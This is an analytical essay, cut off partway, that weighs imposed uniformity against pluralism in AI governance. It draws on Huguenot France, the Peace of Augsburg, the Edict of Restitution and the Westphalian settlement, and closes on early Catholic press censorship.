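# Imposed uniformity and pluralism in governing powerful technologies: the historical record and what it means for AI

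## The question and how history can answer it

People who disagree about religion, justice or the good life often have to live with the same powerful technology, whether a printing press, a weapon or a new kind of crop, and somebody has to decide whose rules apply. A dominant actor (a state, church, alliance or company strong enough to try) can impose one set of norms on everyone. Alternatively, several groups or authorities can keep their own norms under a few shared rules. Rulers have tried both strategies for centuries, and each has produced long-lived arrangements as well as disasters.

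Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the choice. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on building AI that helps people flourish, contrasts Chinese law, which requires generative AI systems to conform to values set by the Communist Party, with proposals to spread oversight across many communities and institutions. Both camps make claims about what lasts, including some about history.

The technologist and writer Ramez Naam makes one of the boldest claims. He contrasts two futures. In the first, the world is under a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own supremacy. Naam has in mind one superintelligent AI, whose safety would depend on how well its builders designed it. In the second, almost everyone has access to powerful AI from many sources, and safety comes from the checks that these many holders place on one another. Naam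 writes that the historical record supports only the second. He argues that plural societies have proved resilient and have done the most for the freedom and well-being of their people, while over-concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century. He therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks AI is too dangerous to be widely held, and asks them for extremely strong evidence that goes beyond hypotheticals.

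Much depends on that historical premise, which Naam states in a few sentences without naming a plural society that lasted or one that fell apart.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, offer a more developed version. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own names. They argue against what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would end up agreeing on a single ethics. They propose to treat disagreement as permanent. On their reading of history, courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise have let people live together without resolving their fundamental disagreements. They draw four design principles for AI from this: contextual grounding, community customisation,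 continual adaptation and polycentric governance. They also predict that AI built to one standard for everybody will provoke resistance, erode trust and destabilise institutions.

The fact that people with deep disagreements have lived side by side does not settle how much a central authority should impose, because they have done so both in tolerant republics and in empires whose subjects kept quiet out of fear. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge coercion as a source of stability, alongside legitimacy, self-interest and inertia. Their example is the federal enforcement of school desegregation after *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 US Supreme Court ruling.

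The opposing worry is that some technologies are too dangerous to be widely held. A commenter on Naam's post asked him to imagine a world with a "wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons". If one careless or malicious holder can harm everyone, each further holder adds risk, and central control may be worth its dangers. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), as summarised in *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025), argues that a singleton could manage existential risk but warns that it could also abuse its power and suppress dissent. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on AI and the balance of power, argues that central functions guard against catastrophe, but that too much centralisation creates single points of failure and a crisis of legitimacy whenever the centre errs.

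### Two strategies and the ground between them

In forced homogenisation, a dominant actor coerces a diverse population into following one set of norms. Under pluralism, groups with different norms keep them and live under some shared rules. One common form of pluralism is polycentric governance, in which several overlapping authorities make rules and none controls the rest.

These are the ends of a scale, and most real arrangements fall between them. Richard Simeon's *Managing Conflicts of Diversity* (2008) describes a continuum of responses to cultural difference. It starts with repression, which has often meant genocide or ethnic cleansing, and passes through exclusion and assimilation to integration, where people of any culture can be full citizens. It ends with minorities governing themselves.

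This scale covers both how alike people become and how much force anyone uses to make them alike, but either can change without the other. Manufacturers who adopt a single screw thread because incompatible screws do not sell become completely uniform on that point without coercion. Voluntary standards like this are therefore not forced homogenisation, however uniform the result.

Assimilation is harder to place. Simeon observes that European states of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries subordinated the cultures of Bretons, Catalans, Scots and Welsh, sometimes by force and sometimes by persuasion, and that immigrants have often wanted to assimilate. State of Nationalism's *Nation-Building* summarises the political scientist Karl Deutsch's argument that modernisation caused much of this assimilation, as people moved to cities, communicated in new ways and took on a common culture. When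 a language fades because its speakers found jobs elsewhere, the outcome may look exactly like that of a ban, but only the ban belongs at the coercive end.

A thin shared rule, such as a ban on one act, may be enforced by police and prisons yet leave each group nearly all of its own norms. Pluralism normally includes some rules like this, so it involves some force.

One kind of regime does not fit on the scale. McGarry (2024), in *Disguising ethnic domination as accommodation or integration*, defines domination as a strategy by which elites organise their own ethnic community and disorganise its rivals. Such a regime is coercive, but it does not try to make everyone alike, because it depends on the difference between groups. McGarry's proxy for domination is the deliberate exclusion of an ethnic community from public power, and by that measure 42 countries (23%) had domination regimes in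 2021. Many such regimes claim to be more benign than they are. The republics of the Soviet Union had a right to secede on paper while Moscow governed them through the Communist Party, and apartheid South Africa presented its "homelands" as self-government for Africans. Classifying these regimes by their constitutions would count them as pluralist, so a better test is who actually makes the decisions.

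### Thin and thick norms

The distinction between thin and thick comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer (1994). *Thick and Thin* begins with television news from 1989 showing demonstrators marching through Prague, some with signs that read "Truth" and others with signs that read "Justice". Walzer knew little of Czech culture and had never lived under communism, but he understood the signs at once and felt that he could have carried them. The marchers wanted leaders who did not lie to them, an end to arbitrary arrests, and laws that applied to party officials too. These demands express thin morality, which people nearly everywhere can recognise. Thick norms are the detailed values and practices of a particular community. When the same marchers later designed a health service, they would argue from their own history and ideas of fairness, and they would not expect Paris or New York to copy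 the result.

Walzer thinks morality is thick from the start, rather than a thin foundation on which each culture builds. The thin part appears only on special occasions, usually in a crisis. He therefore doubts the idea of a universal moral code, which would always reflect the culture that produced it. He also claims that no society can keep trying to put the universal above the particular without a degree of "coercion and uniformity" that people everywhere would find excessive. Walzer asserts this historical generalisation more than he demonstrates it.

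The thin half of the theory also faces a good objection. Law & Liberty's *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin*, a review of the book's reissue, points out that many cultures have permitted slavery, the vile treatment of conquered enemies and deep divisions of caste. The agreement Walzer relies on may be too small to support even a moral minimum, and force may sometimes be necessary to secure one. This matters for institutional design because a rule can be thin, in that it covers little, and still be disputed and hard to enforce. A ban on slavery, for example, is a short rule, but a slaveholding society would see it as an attack on its way of life.

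### What counts as stability

Stability has four measures here.

- **Duration:** how many years the arrangement lasts.
- **Cost in coercion and violence:** the killings, expulsions, imprisonment and policing needed to keep it going. Backlash, a rise in attachment to a norm caused by the attempt to suppress it, pushes this cost up.
- **Survival of shocks:** whether the arrangement outlives a war, an economic collapse or a disputed succession.
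- **Capacity to correct errors:** whether people can find out that a rule does harm and change it without bringing everything down. Exit helps, because people, firms or ideas that can move to another jurisdiction or provider show what the alternative looks like.

The Soviet Union shows how far these can diverge. It lasted from 1922 to 1991 and survived the German invasion of 1941, about as severe a shock as a state can suffer. But it relied on coercion on an enormous scale and was very bad at correcting its mistakes. When Mikhail Gorbachev attempted reform in the 1980s, he inadvertently disabled the Communist Party, as McGarry notes, and the party had held the republics together. Pluralism can also fail. Cyprus became independent in 1960 with a constitution that divided power between Greek and Turkish Cypriots, and by the end of 1963 the two communities were fighting. Unionist domination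 of Northern Ireland, which McGarry dates from 1921 to 1972, lasted almost half a century longer than power-sharing in Cyprus. This is a reason not to judge such arrangements by duration alone.

Counting coercion as a failure of stability arguably biases the comparison towards pluralism. Simeon instead defines stability as the avoidance of violence and of threats to the state, and lists democratic practice, recognition of minorities, social justice and trust as separate criteria that may conflict with it. He also warns against repressing minority claims in the name of order. Keeping the four measures separate, and never adding them into one score, lets a reader who cares only about duration and shocks ignore the rest. Duration is also ambiguous. An arrangement that lasts because nobody can change it is an example of lock-in, in which values or institutions become very hard to alter for a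 very long time. Whether that is a success depends on whether the values were good.

### Why the past is a poor laboratory

An easy mistake is to choose cases by how they turned out. The political scientist Barbara Geddes (1990) demonstrates the problem in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Scholars who wanted to explain rapid economic growth had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. Governments in all five kept tight control over workers, and many of the scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth per head from 1960 to 1982. Within East Asia, repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across the whole sample it accounted for 7%, and the slope was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries had repressed their workers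 just as often, but the scholars had not studied them. Geddes cautions that such a simple test cannot disprove the hypothesis.

Naam's claim has the same form as the one Geddes criticized. Many resilient societies are plural, but to learn whether pluralism helps make societies resilient, we also need to examine plural societies that collapsed and uniform ones that endured.

Another problem is that rulers do not choose their strategies at random. They often impose uniformity because a conflict already exists, and the policy then appears to have caused it. Harris Mylonas (2012), in *The Politics of Nation-Building*, argues that a state's treatment of a minority depends on its foreign policy goals and its relations with the minority's foreign backers. According to a review of the book in E-International Relations, Mylonas expects accommodation when an ally backs the group, and exclusion when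 an enemy backs it and the state wants to change the international order. If so, accommodated minorities will tend to look more peaceful than excluded ones even if accommodation does nothing. The bias can also make assimilation look more effective than it is. Mylonas expects states to assimilate groups that have no outside support, and such groups are probably easier to absorb.

Some of the evidence has also disappeared. In *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, Waldner and Smith examine the well-known finding that oil wealth helps autocracies survive. They argue that oil also influenced which territories on the Arabian Peninsula became sovereign countries, so a dataset of existing countries is already a selected sample. Once they correct for this, the effect of oil on autocratic survival is negligible. Forced homogenisation selects cases in the same way. If it succeeds completely,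 the minority no longer exists to file complaints or appear in lists of ethnic conflicts, and the country looks as though it had always been uniform. This hides the harm the policy did to people, and anyone who studies only countries that still have minorities will also miss the cases where the policy succeeded.

Finally, there are few independent cases. Rulers copy each other, and large events affect many regimes at once. McGarry writes that before 1945 domination regimes justified themselves in openly racist terms. The Allied victory discredited that language internationally, and the regimes changed their justifications. Because these changes share a cause, they are not separate pieces of evidence.

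The underlying question is what AI is a case of, and better data would not answer it. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, notes that scholars often get stuck on the appropriate frame of comparison, and that this choice is crucial to judging bias. Naam compares a world of many AI systems to a plural society, while his commenter compares it to a world of many arsenals, and each could be right about his own comparison.

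### How the cases were chosen

Choosing cases at random would not help much. Seawright and Gerring (2008), in *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, grant that deliberate selection invites bias, but they warn that random selection is also likely to cause serious problems when the sample is very small. The cases that follow were chosen deliberately so that each strategy appears with both successes and failures. Geddes gives qualified credit to a similar design in Theda Skocpol's work on revolutions, which compared France, Russia and China with countries that had no revolution.

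Some of the cases concern technologies (the printing press, firearms, nuclear weapons, genetically modified crops), and others concern what a population believes or which language it speaks. The difference affects how coercion works. Officials can count and collect guns, but to stamp out a faith they have to find out what people think, and people can lie. AI shares features with both kinds of case. It runs on hardware that a state can locate, and its answers to millions of users carry norms about what is true, polite or permissible.

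A selection of cases this small cannot show how often either strategy succeeds, but it can test sweeping claims. For example, a single case of imposed uniformity that lasted for centuries with tolerable harm would seriously weaken the claim that only plural arrangements succeed, and so would a power-sharing constitution that ended in civil war.

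## Religious division in France and the Holy Roman Empire

Martin Luther's break with Rome in 1517 started a quarrel that neither France nor the Holy Roman Empire could settle by persuasion. By the 1560s both had large Catholic and Protestant populations who regarded each other's worship as an offence against God. Protestants were also divided. Lutherans held to the Augsburg Confession, a statement of doctrine from 1530, while the Reformed, or Calvinists, followed John Calvin of Geneva. The French Protestants, known as Huguenots, were nearly all Reformed.

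Rulers in both places tried war, then compromise, and then imposed their own terms when they felt strong enough. In March 1629 Emperor Ferdinand II, having beaten his Protestant opponents, ordered them to give back church property that some had held for three generations. His order collapsed within six years. That June, Louis XIII of France, who had also beaten his Protestant opponents, took away their fortresses but let them keep their churches. These terms held for half a century, until his son Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship altogether. That ban lasted for about a hundred years.

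The comparison is imperfect because France and the Empire differed in other ways. France had one king and one royal army. *France's Economic Wound* (Diebolt and Huesler, 2025) puts the Huguenots at around a tenth of the French population before 1598. The Empire consisted of several hundred principalities, bishoprics and cities under an elected emperor, and its Protestants included many princes with their own soldiers.

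### From the Edict of Nantes to the edict of 1787

France fought a series of religious wars between 1562 and 1598. In the worst episode, the St Bartholomew's Day Massacre of 1572, Catholics killed thousands of Huguenots (French Protestants). Henry IV, a Huguenot leader who had become a Catholic to secure the throne, ended the wars with the Edict of Nantes in 1598. The edict gave Protestants freedom of conscience throughout the kingdom but let them worship in public only in certain places, mainly those where they had held services in 1596 and 1597. They could hold public office, and special courts with judges of both faiths heard their lawsuits. Henry issued separate warrants that let them keep about 150 fortified towns and other strongholds, many with garrisons that the crown helped to pay for.

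The strongholds made the promise credible because the Huguenots could defend themselves rather than rely on the king's word. But the strongholds also gave later kings a reason to break it. Louis XIII fought the Huguenots repeatedly in the 1620s and won decisively by besieging their main port, La Rochelle, in 1627 and 1628. English fleets failed to relieve the town, and hunger and disease killed most of its people before it surrendered. The Peace of Alès in 1629 took away the Huguenots' fortresses and political assemblies but preserved their right to worship. The king imposed a thin rule against private armies and left the community's thick norms alone.

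This worked well for a generation. When nobles and judges rebelled against the crown between 1648 and 1653, the Huguenots mostly stayed loyal. But only the king's word now protected them. According to *Background of the Huguenot Migration*, Louis XIV, who took personal charge of the government in 1661, saw the existence of two confessions as an obstacle to absolute rule. Diebolt and Huesler count more than 300 restrictive decrees between 1661 and 1685, which shut Protestants out of professions, offices and guilds.

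French Protestants began converting in large numbers under the *dragonnades*, the forced billeting of dragoons (mounted soldiers) on Protestant households. The crown had few barracks and routinely lodged troops with civilians, so the practice needed no new law. In 1681 the royal official in charge of Poitou, in western France, began to send a disproportionate number of soldiers to Protestant homes and to exempt families who converted. The soldiers ate the household's stores, sold or smashed its furniture and often beat its members. They left when the family signed a statement renouncing its faith. The official reported more than 30,000 conversions by the end of the year. The king recalled him after protests abroad, but in 1685 the crown used the same method on a much larger scale. Whole towns converted when they heard that troops were approaching. Estimates of the conversions that year run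 to several hundred thousand.

In October 1685 Louis revoked the Edict of Nantes. In the preamble to his new edict, he argued that most Huguenots had already become Catholics, so the old one no longer served a purpose. He banned Protestant worship, ordered Protestant churches demolished, required Catholic baptism for Protestants' children and gave pastors two weeks to leave the country.

Louis wanted a Catholic population and tried to stop everyone else from leaving, although Diebolt and Huesler, like many others, write that the revocation "expelled" the Huguenots. Hornung's *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology* (2014) lists penalties for leaving that included life imprisonment and death. The king had expected only debtors and people without property or skills to want to leave, but about 200,000 people fled, many of them skilled craftsmen and merchants. Some 50,000 went to England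 and an estimated 43,000 to German territories. Historians usually put the Huguenot population of the early 1680s at between 700,000 and 800,000, so more than half a million stayed, and nearly all of them nominally became Catholics.

Many had converted in name only. In the Cévennes, a mountainous district in the south, lay preachers held secret services, and in 1702 a band of Protestants killed a priest who had been holding other Protestants prisoner. In the Camisard revolt that followed, a few thousand peasants and artisans tied down some 20,000 royal troops for two years. The army burned several hundred villages and hamlets to deprive the rebels of food and shelter. The main fighting ended in 1704, when the royal commander negotiated the surrender of a leading rebel. Protestants elsewhere resisted more quietly, meeting in fields and barns, and from 1715 a clandestine church held its own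 synods. The authorities hanged a pastor as late as 1762.

The fiction that France had no Protestants also caused administrative trouble. Catholic priests kept the registers of births and marriages, so the law did not recognise couples married by a Protestant pastor, and their children could have difficulty inheriting. Louis XVI's edict of 1787 let non-Catholics register births, marriages and deaths without pretending to be Catholics. It did not restore public worship, which returned with the Revolution two years later.

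### What the refugees took with them

The best evidence on the economic effects of the revocation comes from Prussia. Three weeks after Louis revoked the edict, Frederick William, the Reformed ruler of mostly Lutheran Brandenburg-Prussia, invited the Huguenots to settle. He offered them abandoned houses, exemption from most taxes for 15 years and loans for new workshops. Between 16,000 and 20,000 came, to a country of about 1.5 million people. Hornung investigated whether textile firms in the towns that received them were more productive a century later.

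He matched lists of the Huguenots living in each town in 1700 with a survey from 1802 that covered 750 textile manufactories in 342 towns. His basic equation is:

log output = α + β₁ log workers + β₂ log looms + β₃ log materials + φ × (Huguenot share) + controls

The Huguenot share is the number of Huguenots in 1700 divided by the town's population in 1730, the year of the first extensive census. Hornung estimates the coefficient φ at about 1.5, which means that each extra percentage point of Huguenots in a town goes with roughly 1.5% more output from a firm with the same workers, looms and materials. The share averaged 5.8% in the towns that took in refugees, which implies a productivity advantage of about 9%.

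Officials might have sent the refugees to towns that already had good prospects, so Hornung predicts where Huguenots settled from towns' population losses in the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648), which were mostly due to plague. Prussia steered Huguenots towards towns that had lost many people, and the losses show no significant correlation with a town's earlier size, trade links or markets. With this method, the estimated effect ranges from about 1.7 to 3.5. However, the losses predict settlement rather weakly. The usual test statistic is between 3.7 and 5.7, below the conventional threshold of 10, and exceeds 10 only when he uses the number of Huguenot textile workers instead of the Huguenot share.

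Another of his checks is more persuasive. He finds no significant effect overall among 694 manufactories outside textiles, and the only industry that shows one is soap, which Huguenots made for washing wool. If Huguenots had simply settled in towns that were good for business, the tanners and metalworkers there should have done better too.

The benefits came slowly. Many of the large manufactories that Huguenots founded with Prussian subsidies failed because few Prussians could afford luxury goods. Hornung thinks the lasting gain came from native apprentices and workers who learned the Huguenots' techniques.

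Prussia's gain does not measure France's loss, because a craft taught in Berlin could still be practised in Lyon. The economic historian Warren Scoville, in a 1960 book on the persecution of the Huguenots, doubted that it did great damage to the French economy as a whole. France did stagnate after 1685, but it also fought two exhausting wars between 1688 and 1714, taxed heavily to pay for them, and suffered disastrous harvests in 1693 and 1709. Most Huguenots had stayed, and many carried on their businesses as nominal Catholics. Scoville therefore thought the revocation was a minor cause of the stagnation. Hornung cites his view that the refugees did not speed up English growth in the short run or close Germany's technological gap, although he thought the long-term gains easily covered the cost of taking them in.

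Diebolt and Huesler have since tried to measure the French losses directly. They collected baptism registers from about 120 Protestant congregations between 1570 and 1700, and compared the decline in baptisms with industrial censuses from 1839 and 1860. They compared districts within the same *département*, which removes many regional differences. A fall of about 20% in Huguenot baptisms was associated with 5.8% lower industrial employment, 4.4% fewer establishments and 5.1% lower wages in 1839. In 1860 industrial output was still 2.8% lower. The damage was worst in places far from universities, printing presses and commercial centres, where presumably nobody could replace the lost skills.

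These results are compatible with much of what Scoville argued. Protestant baptisms fall when a family converts as well as when it leaves, and converts kept their skills in France. A district might also have lost its Protestants because its trade was already failing. Comparing districts cannot produce a national total, because some of the work that left one district may have moved to another. The revocation could have done lasting harm to particular towns and still have made little difference to the kingdom's total output.

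### Did the revocation work?

The revocation was fairly successful by its own aim. Protestants fell from around a tenth of the French population at their height to perhaps 2% by the 1780s. In much of northern France, where they lived scattered among Catholics, their communities almost disappeared. France had been through more than three decades of religious war in the sixteenth century and more fighting in the 1620s, but after 1685 it had only one serious revolt, which never spread far beyond a single region. A defender of Louis XIV could add that the Empire, which had accepted two religions in 1555, went on to suffer the most destructive war in its history.

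The timing does not fit this account very well. The last Huguenot war that threatened the crown ended in 1629, when the Protestants lost their fortresses. Protestantism then remained legal for 56 years without a religious war, and the one serious revolt came after the ban. This suggests that disarmament was the main reason the peace held. The Protestant share of the population had also dropped below 4% by the early 1680s, before the ban, through war, emigration, discrimination and ordinary conversion. Estimates for the 1780s are around half a million, close to the number who had stayed behind in 1685, though the French population had grown considerably. The ban may therefore have reduced Protestant numbers mainly by driving people abroad. It was least effective in places like the Cévennes, where Protestants formed the majority and could raise their children in the faith at home.

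If Protestantism had stayed legal, French Protestants might also have become dangerous again in the wars of Louis XIV's later reign, when France was fighting England and the Dutch. But the revocation itself gave those enemies several regiments of Huguenot refugees.

Louis could act as he did partly because no foreign power was ready to stop him. In 1685 England had a new Catholic king, and France was the strongest military power in Europe. This fits Mylonas's expectation that states will assimilate minorities who lack outside support. German Protestants were in a much better position.

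### The Peace of Augsburg and its gaps

The Empire reached its first lasting compromise four decades before France did. After two wars, the future emperor Ferdinand I and the leading princes agreed to the Peace of Augsburg in 1555. The emperor and the Empire's rulers promised not to fight one another over religion. Each prince could choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for his territory, and subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave. A jurist summed this up in 1612 as *cuius regio, eius religio* ("whose the rule, his the religion"). Imperial cities that already had both kinds of worship had to keep both.

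Augsburg was thus a pluralist arrangement among rulers that let each of them impose religious uniformity within his own territory. Its practical merit was that people could often move a short distance to live under a prince of their own faith. RETOPEA's *Augsburg 1555* credits it with a long peace in the German lands, which lasted until 1618.

The peace expressly excluded everyone who was neither Catholic nor Lutheran. In 1555 this mainly affected the Anabaptists, who rejected infant baptism and had few powerful allies. But over the following decades several princes converted to the Reformed faith, including the Elector Palatine, one of the seven men who chose the emperor. This left a growing and well-armed party without secure protection under the settlement.

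Two clauses also remained in dispute. One, the ecclesiastical reservation, concerned Catholic bishops who ruled territories as princes. If such a bishop turned Lutheran, he might try to make his territory Lutheran too, and enough conversions could change the balance between Catholics and Protestants in the Empire. The parties failed to agree on this point, as the text records. Ferdinand then decreed on his own authority that a bishop who changed religion must give up his office and its income. Many Protestants later denied that they had ever accepted this, and they widely ignored it in northern and eastern Germany.

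The other dispute was about monasteries and similar property inside the princes' territories. Protestant rulers could keep what they had seized before the Treaty of Passau in 1552. Many kept seizing property after that, arguing that a prince's right to reform the church in his lands included its monasteries. Catholics replied that Augsburg protected whatever the clergy had still owned in 1552.

The parties could tolerate these gaps while they expected the peace to be temporary. According to *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)*, from German History in Documents and Images, everyone agreed that it should apply only until Christians reunited. They never did, and each side kept interpreting the text in its own favour.

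### The Edict of Restitution

The Thirty Years' War began in 1618 with a Protestant revolt in Bohemia against Habsburg rule. By 1628 the armies of Emperor Ferdinand II and his Catholic allies had crushed the revolt, driven the Elector Palatine from his lands and beaten the king of Denmark. Ferdinand now had more power in Germany than any emperor since Charles V in the 1540s.

On 6 March 1629 Ferdinand used this power to settle the disputed clauses. His Edict of Restitution ordered Protestants to return all church property they had taken since 1552. German History in Documents and Images' *The Catholic Triumph* puts the total at more than a dozen prince-bishoprics and some 500 monasteries and other foundations. EBSCO's *Edict of Restitution* lists the archbishoprics of Magdeburg and Bremen and twelve bishoprics. The edict also confirmed that Catholic rulers could make their subjects conform,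 and it again denied Calvinists any protection.

Ferdinand had a reasonable legal case, since the wording of the 1555 settlement supported him on several points, but his procedure was much harder to defend. He bypassed the Imperial Diet, the assembly of princes and cities that shared in making the Empire's laws. He sent commissioners to take possession of the property and threatened anyone who resisted with outlawry and the loss of all rights, without further trial. Catholic princes wanted the church lands back, but they did not want to live under an emperor who could treat a prince this way.

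In the summer of 1630 the electors, Catholics among them, pressed Ferdinand into dismissing his best general, Albrecht von Wallenstein. That summer King Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden landed on the Baltic coast with an army. Austria-Forum's *Restitutionsedikt* attributes his decision to the conflict over the edict, though Sweden also wanted to keep imperial forces away from the Baltic. In May 1631 Catholic troops stormed and burned Magdeburg, one of the places claimed under the edict, and about 20,000 people died. The Protestant electors of Saxony and Brandenburg, who had tried to stay out of the war, joined the Swedes within months. Catholic France was already paying for the Swedish army, and in 1635 it entered the war itself.

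Ferdinand gave way that year, suspending the edict for forty years in the Peace of Prague, and the settlement of 1648 annulled it. Protestants did hand over some of the property, according to German History in Documents and Images, so Austria-Forum slightly overstates the failure in saying that the edict was never realised.

The emperor was winning the eleven-year-old war when he issued the edict. It gave neutral Protestants and foreign kings a cause to fight for, and the war continued for another nineteen years. In the Prussian towns for which Hornung has usable figures, the population fell by more than half on average during the war, though mostly from plague. Magdeburg was still partly in ruins in the 1680s, when Frederick William chose it as a home for Huguenot refugees.

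### The devices of 1648

The Peace of Westphalia consisted of two treaties, and most of its religious rules are in the one signed at Osnabrück (abridged translation in German History in Documents and Images). The negotiators left open whose religion was true, and even who had been right about the law in 1555, and looked for rules that people could apply while still disagreeing about both.

**The reference year.** Whoever held a piece of church property on 1 January 1624 would keep it or get it back. Communities that had worshipped publicly or privately at any time during 1624 could continue to do so. The year was a compromise between Protestants, who had asked for 1618, before their defeats, and Catholics, who had asked for a date after their victories.

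To see how the rule worked, suppose a small town belongs to a Lutheran duke. Lutherans took over its parish church in 1560, but a few friars still live in the friary and say mass there for the town's Catholics. In 1629 the emperor's commissioners give the parish church to the Catholics. In 1632 the Swedes return it to the Lutherans and drive out the friars. In 1635 imperial troops give the church back to the Catholics and bring back the friars, and Catholics still hold both buildings when the war ends.

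Under the treaty, each building goes to whoever held it on 1 January 1624. The Lutherans get the parish church and the friars keep the friary. It does not matter that the takeover of 1560 came after the Treaty of Passau, or that Catholics held the church in 1648. The Catholics who went to mass at the friary in 1624 may continue to do so. If the duke becomes a Catholic in 1660, he still cannot take the parish church from the Lutherans.

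This last consequence was the largest change from Augsburg, because a ruler's faith no longer determined that of his subjects. When the Elector of Saxony became a Catholic in 1697 to win the Polish crown, Saxony, the homeland of Lutheranism, remained Lutheran. The treaty could also protect a minority from a new ruler. It gave the Lower Palatinate back to a Reformed prince but let the Lutherans of Oppenheim, a town on the Rhine, keep the churches they had held in 1624.

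**Private worship and the right to emigrate.** People whose faith had held no services in a place in 1624 received weaker rights. They could pray at home, attend services in a neighbouring territory and send their children to schools of their own confession elsewhere. Rulers could not exclude them from guilds, inheritances, hospitals or churchyards because of their religion. They could also emigrate. Those who did could either sell their property or have relatives manage it, and could come back to look after any property they kept.

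German History in Documents and Images describes this as the end of the ruler's right to make subjects choose between conformity and emigration. But the treaty's emigration clause also provides for people whose lord orders them to leave. They had at least three years to go, whereas Louis XIV later gave Protestant pastors two weeks and forbade other Protestants to leave.

**Separate voting.** Catholics had more votes than Protestants in the Imperial Diet, so majority voting would have let them decide every religious question. The treaty provided that whenever the two confessions took opposite sides, even on a matter that was not strictly religious, the Diet would divide into a Catholic and a Protestant body. The two bodies had to reach an amicable agreement, so neither could outvote the other. The negotiators failed to agree on whether the rule should apply to taxes and left that question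 to the next Diet.

The treaty required parity in some institutions, giving each side equal numbers regardless of its size. Augsburg, Dinkelsbühl, Biberach and Ravensburg had to divide council seats and other public offices equally between Catholics and Lutherans, a fixed division of power like the one Lebanon later adopted. The bishopric of Osnabrück instead alternated between a Catholic bishop and a Protestant prince of the house of Brunswick-Lüneburg.

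The treaty also included the Reformed in the settlement, which closed the most dangerous gap left by Augsburg. It did not extend toleration to anyone else. Magistrates had to forbid preaching, teaching or writing against the peace, so even this pluralist arrangement relied on some censorship.

These devices would have meant little without enforcement. The Edict of Nantes also had a reference date for worship and courts with judges from both faiths, but they did not save it once the king no longer wanted it. After 1629 nobody in France could make the king keep his promises. The Westphalian treaty bound all its parties, including the Swedish crown, to defend its terms whatever their own religion. If three years of peaceful efforts failed to resolve a violation, they had to help the injured side. Many of them had armies, so an emperor who repeated the edict of 1629 could expect another war.

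The Habsburgs exempted most of their own lands from these protections. They had been suppressing Protestantism in Bohemia and Austria since the 1620s, and the treaty let Protestant exiles return only if they obeyed local laws. Both countries became overwhelmingly Catholic and stayed so. An account of the Empire as a success for pluralism needs to include these territories, because forced homogenisation succeeded there under the same treaty.

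### How the two arrangements score

| Measure | France after 1685 | The Empire after 1648 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 102 years, until the edict of 1787 | About 155 years, until 1803 |
| Cost in coercion and violence | High: billeting, prison and the galleys, about 200,000 refugees, a regional revolt | Low in most territories, high in the Habsburg lands and in occasional expulsions |
| Survival of shocks | Good: two major wars, famine and the Camisard revolt | Good: rulers' conversions and wars between Catholic and Protestant states |
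| Capacity to correct errors | Poor for a century, then reform by royal decree | Good for individual disputes, poor for the rules themselves |

The Empire does better on duration, but the other arrangements complicate any general lesson. The Edict of Nantes lasted 87 years, and the Peace of Augsburg lasted 63 years before war broke out. The French ban, which imposed uniformity, outlasted both, so the claim that only plural arrangements last is false if it refers to duration alone.

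Which approach did more harm depends on the starting date. From 1648 onwards the Empire looks far better than France. Its worst later episode was probably in 1731, when the Archbishop of Salzburg decided to expel about 20,000 Lutherans, many of them with much less notice than the treaty required. Prussia took most of them in, and Protestant governments protested but did not go to war. But the Westphalian rules were agreed at the end of a war that killed millions, and gaps in an earlier pluralist settlement had helped to cause that war. Attributing the war to pluralism makes pluralism far more harmful than the revocation, while attributing it to Ferdinand's attempt at imposition reverses that conclusion. Both contributed, since the fighting began eleven years before Ferdinand's edict and lasted nineteen years after it.

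Both systems withstood severe shocks. France kept its ban through the wars of Louis XIV and the famine of 1709. The Empire survived the Seven Years' War (1756–1763), in which Protestant Prussia fought Catholic Austria without setting off a general religious war in Germany. But under pressure from Napoleon's France, the Empire abolished nearly all its church-ruled territories in 1803 and dissolved in 1806.

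Neither arrangement was good at correcting its mistakes. The French crown based its policy on conversions made under threat, then treated their number as evidence that Protestantism was finished. Officials who knew better had little reason to say so. German rulers had more chances to learn, because subjects could leave and neighbours such as Prussia competed for them. But the reference year had fixed the religious map as it stood in 1624. In the Diet, each confession could block changes, and new religious groups had no way to gain recognition.

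Wider toleration came mostly from individual rulers who acted alone. Emperor Joseph II granted limited rights of worship to Protestants and Orthodox Christians in the Habsburg lands in 1781, and Louis XVI gave French Protestants legal status in 1787. Each used a single decree to relax restrictions that earlier decrees had imposed. An absolute ruler could correct an error faster than the Diet could, but subjects had to wait until a ruler was willing to do so.

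## Control of the printing press in Catholic Europe

The rulers who quarrelled over churches and monasteries also tried to control books, which cross borders more easily than congregations do. Before the 1450s, scribes in Europe copied each text by hand, so a bishop could sometimes suppress a work by burning a few dozen manuscripts. A printer with movable type could produce a thousand copies in a few weeks, and a printer in another town could set a new edition from a single surviving copy.

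Early printers made missals and indulgences for the Church, but popes soon tried to regulate printing. *Freedom of the Press?* (Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert, 2018) traces papal controls to 1479, when Sixtus IV let the University of Cologne punish people who printed or sold heretical books. Early measures like this dealt with particular works and places, and did not stop Luther. The paper cites Jared Rubin's finding that cities with a press by 1500 were significantly more likely to accept the Reformation. Towns with presses also tended to be rich and well connected, so the effect of printing is hard to isolate. But the Bohemian reformer Jan Hus, whom a church council burned in 1415, had attacked the Church on similar grounds before printing existed, and his movement never spread far beyond Bohemia.

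### How the Index worked

Catholic authorities responded with lists of banned books. The University of Paris issued one in 1544, and Louvain, Venice, Spain and Portugal followed. In 1559 Pope Paul IV published the first Roman Index of Prohibited Books. Churchmen read the lists aloud from pulpits, nailed them to cathedral doors and handed them to booksellers (Marcus, *Forbidden Knowledge*, 2020).

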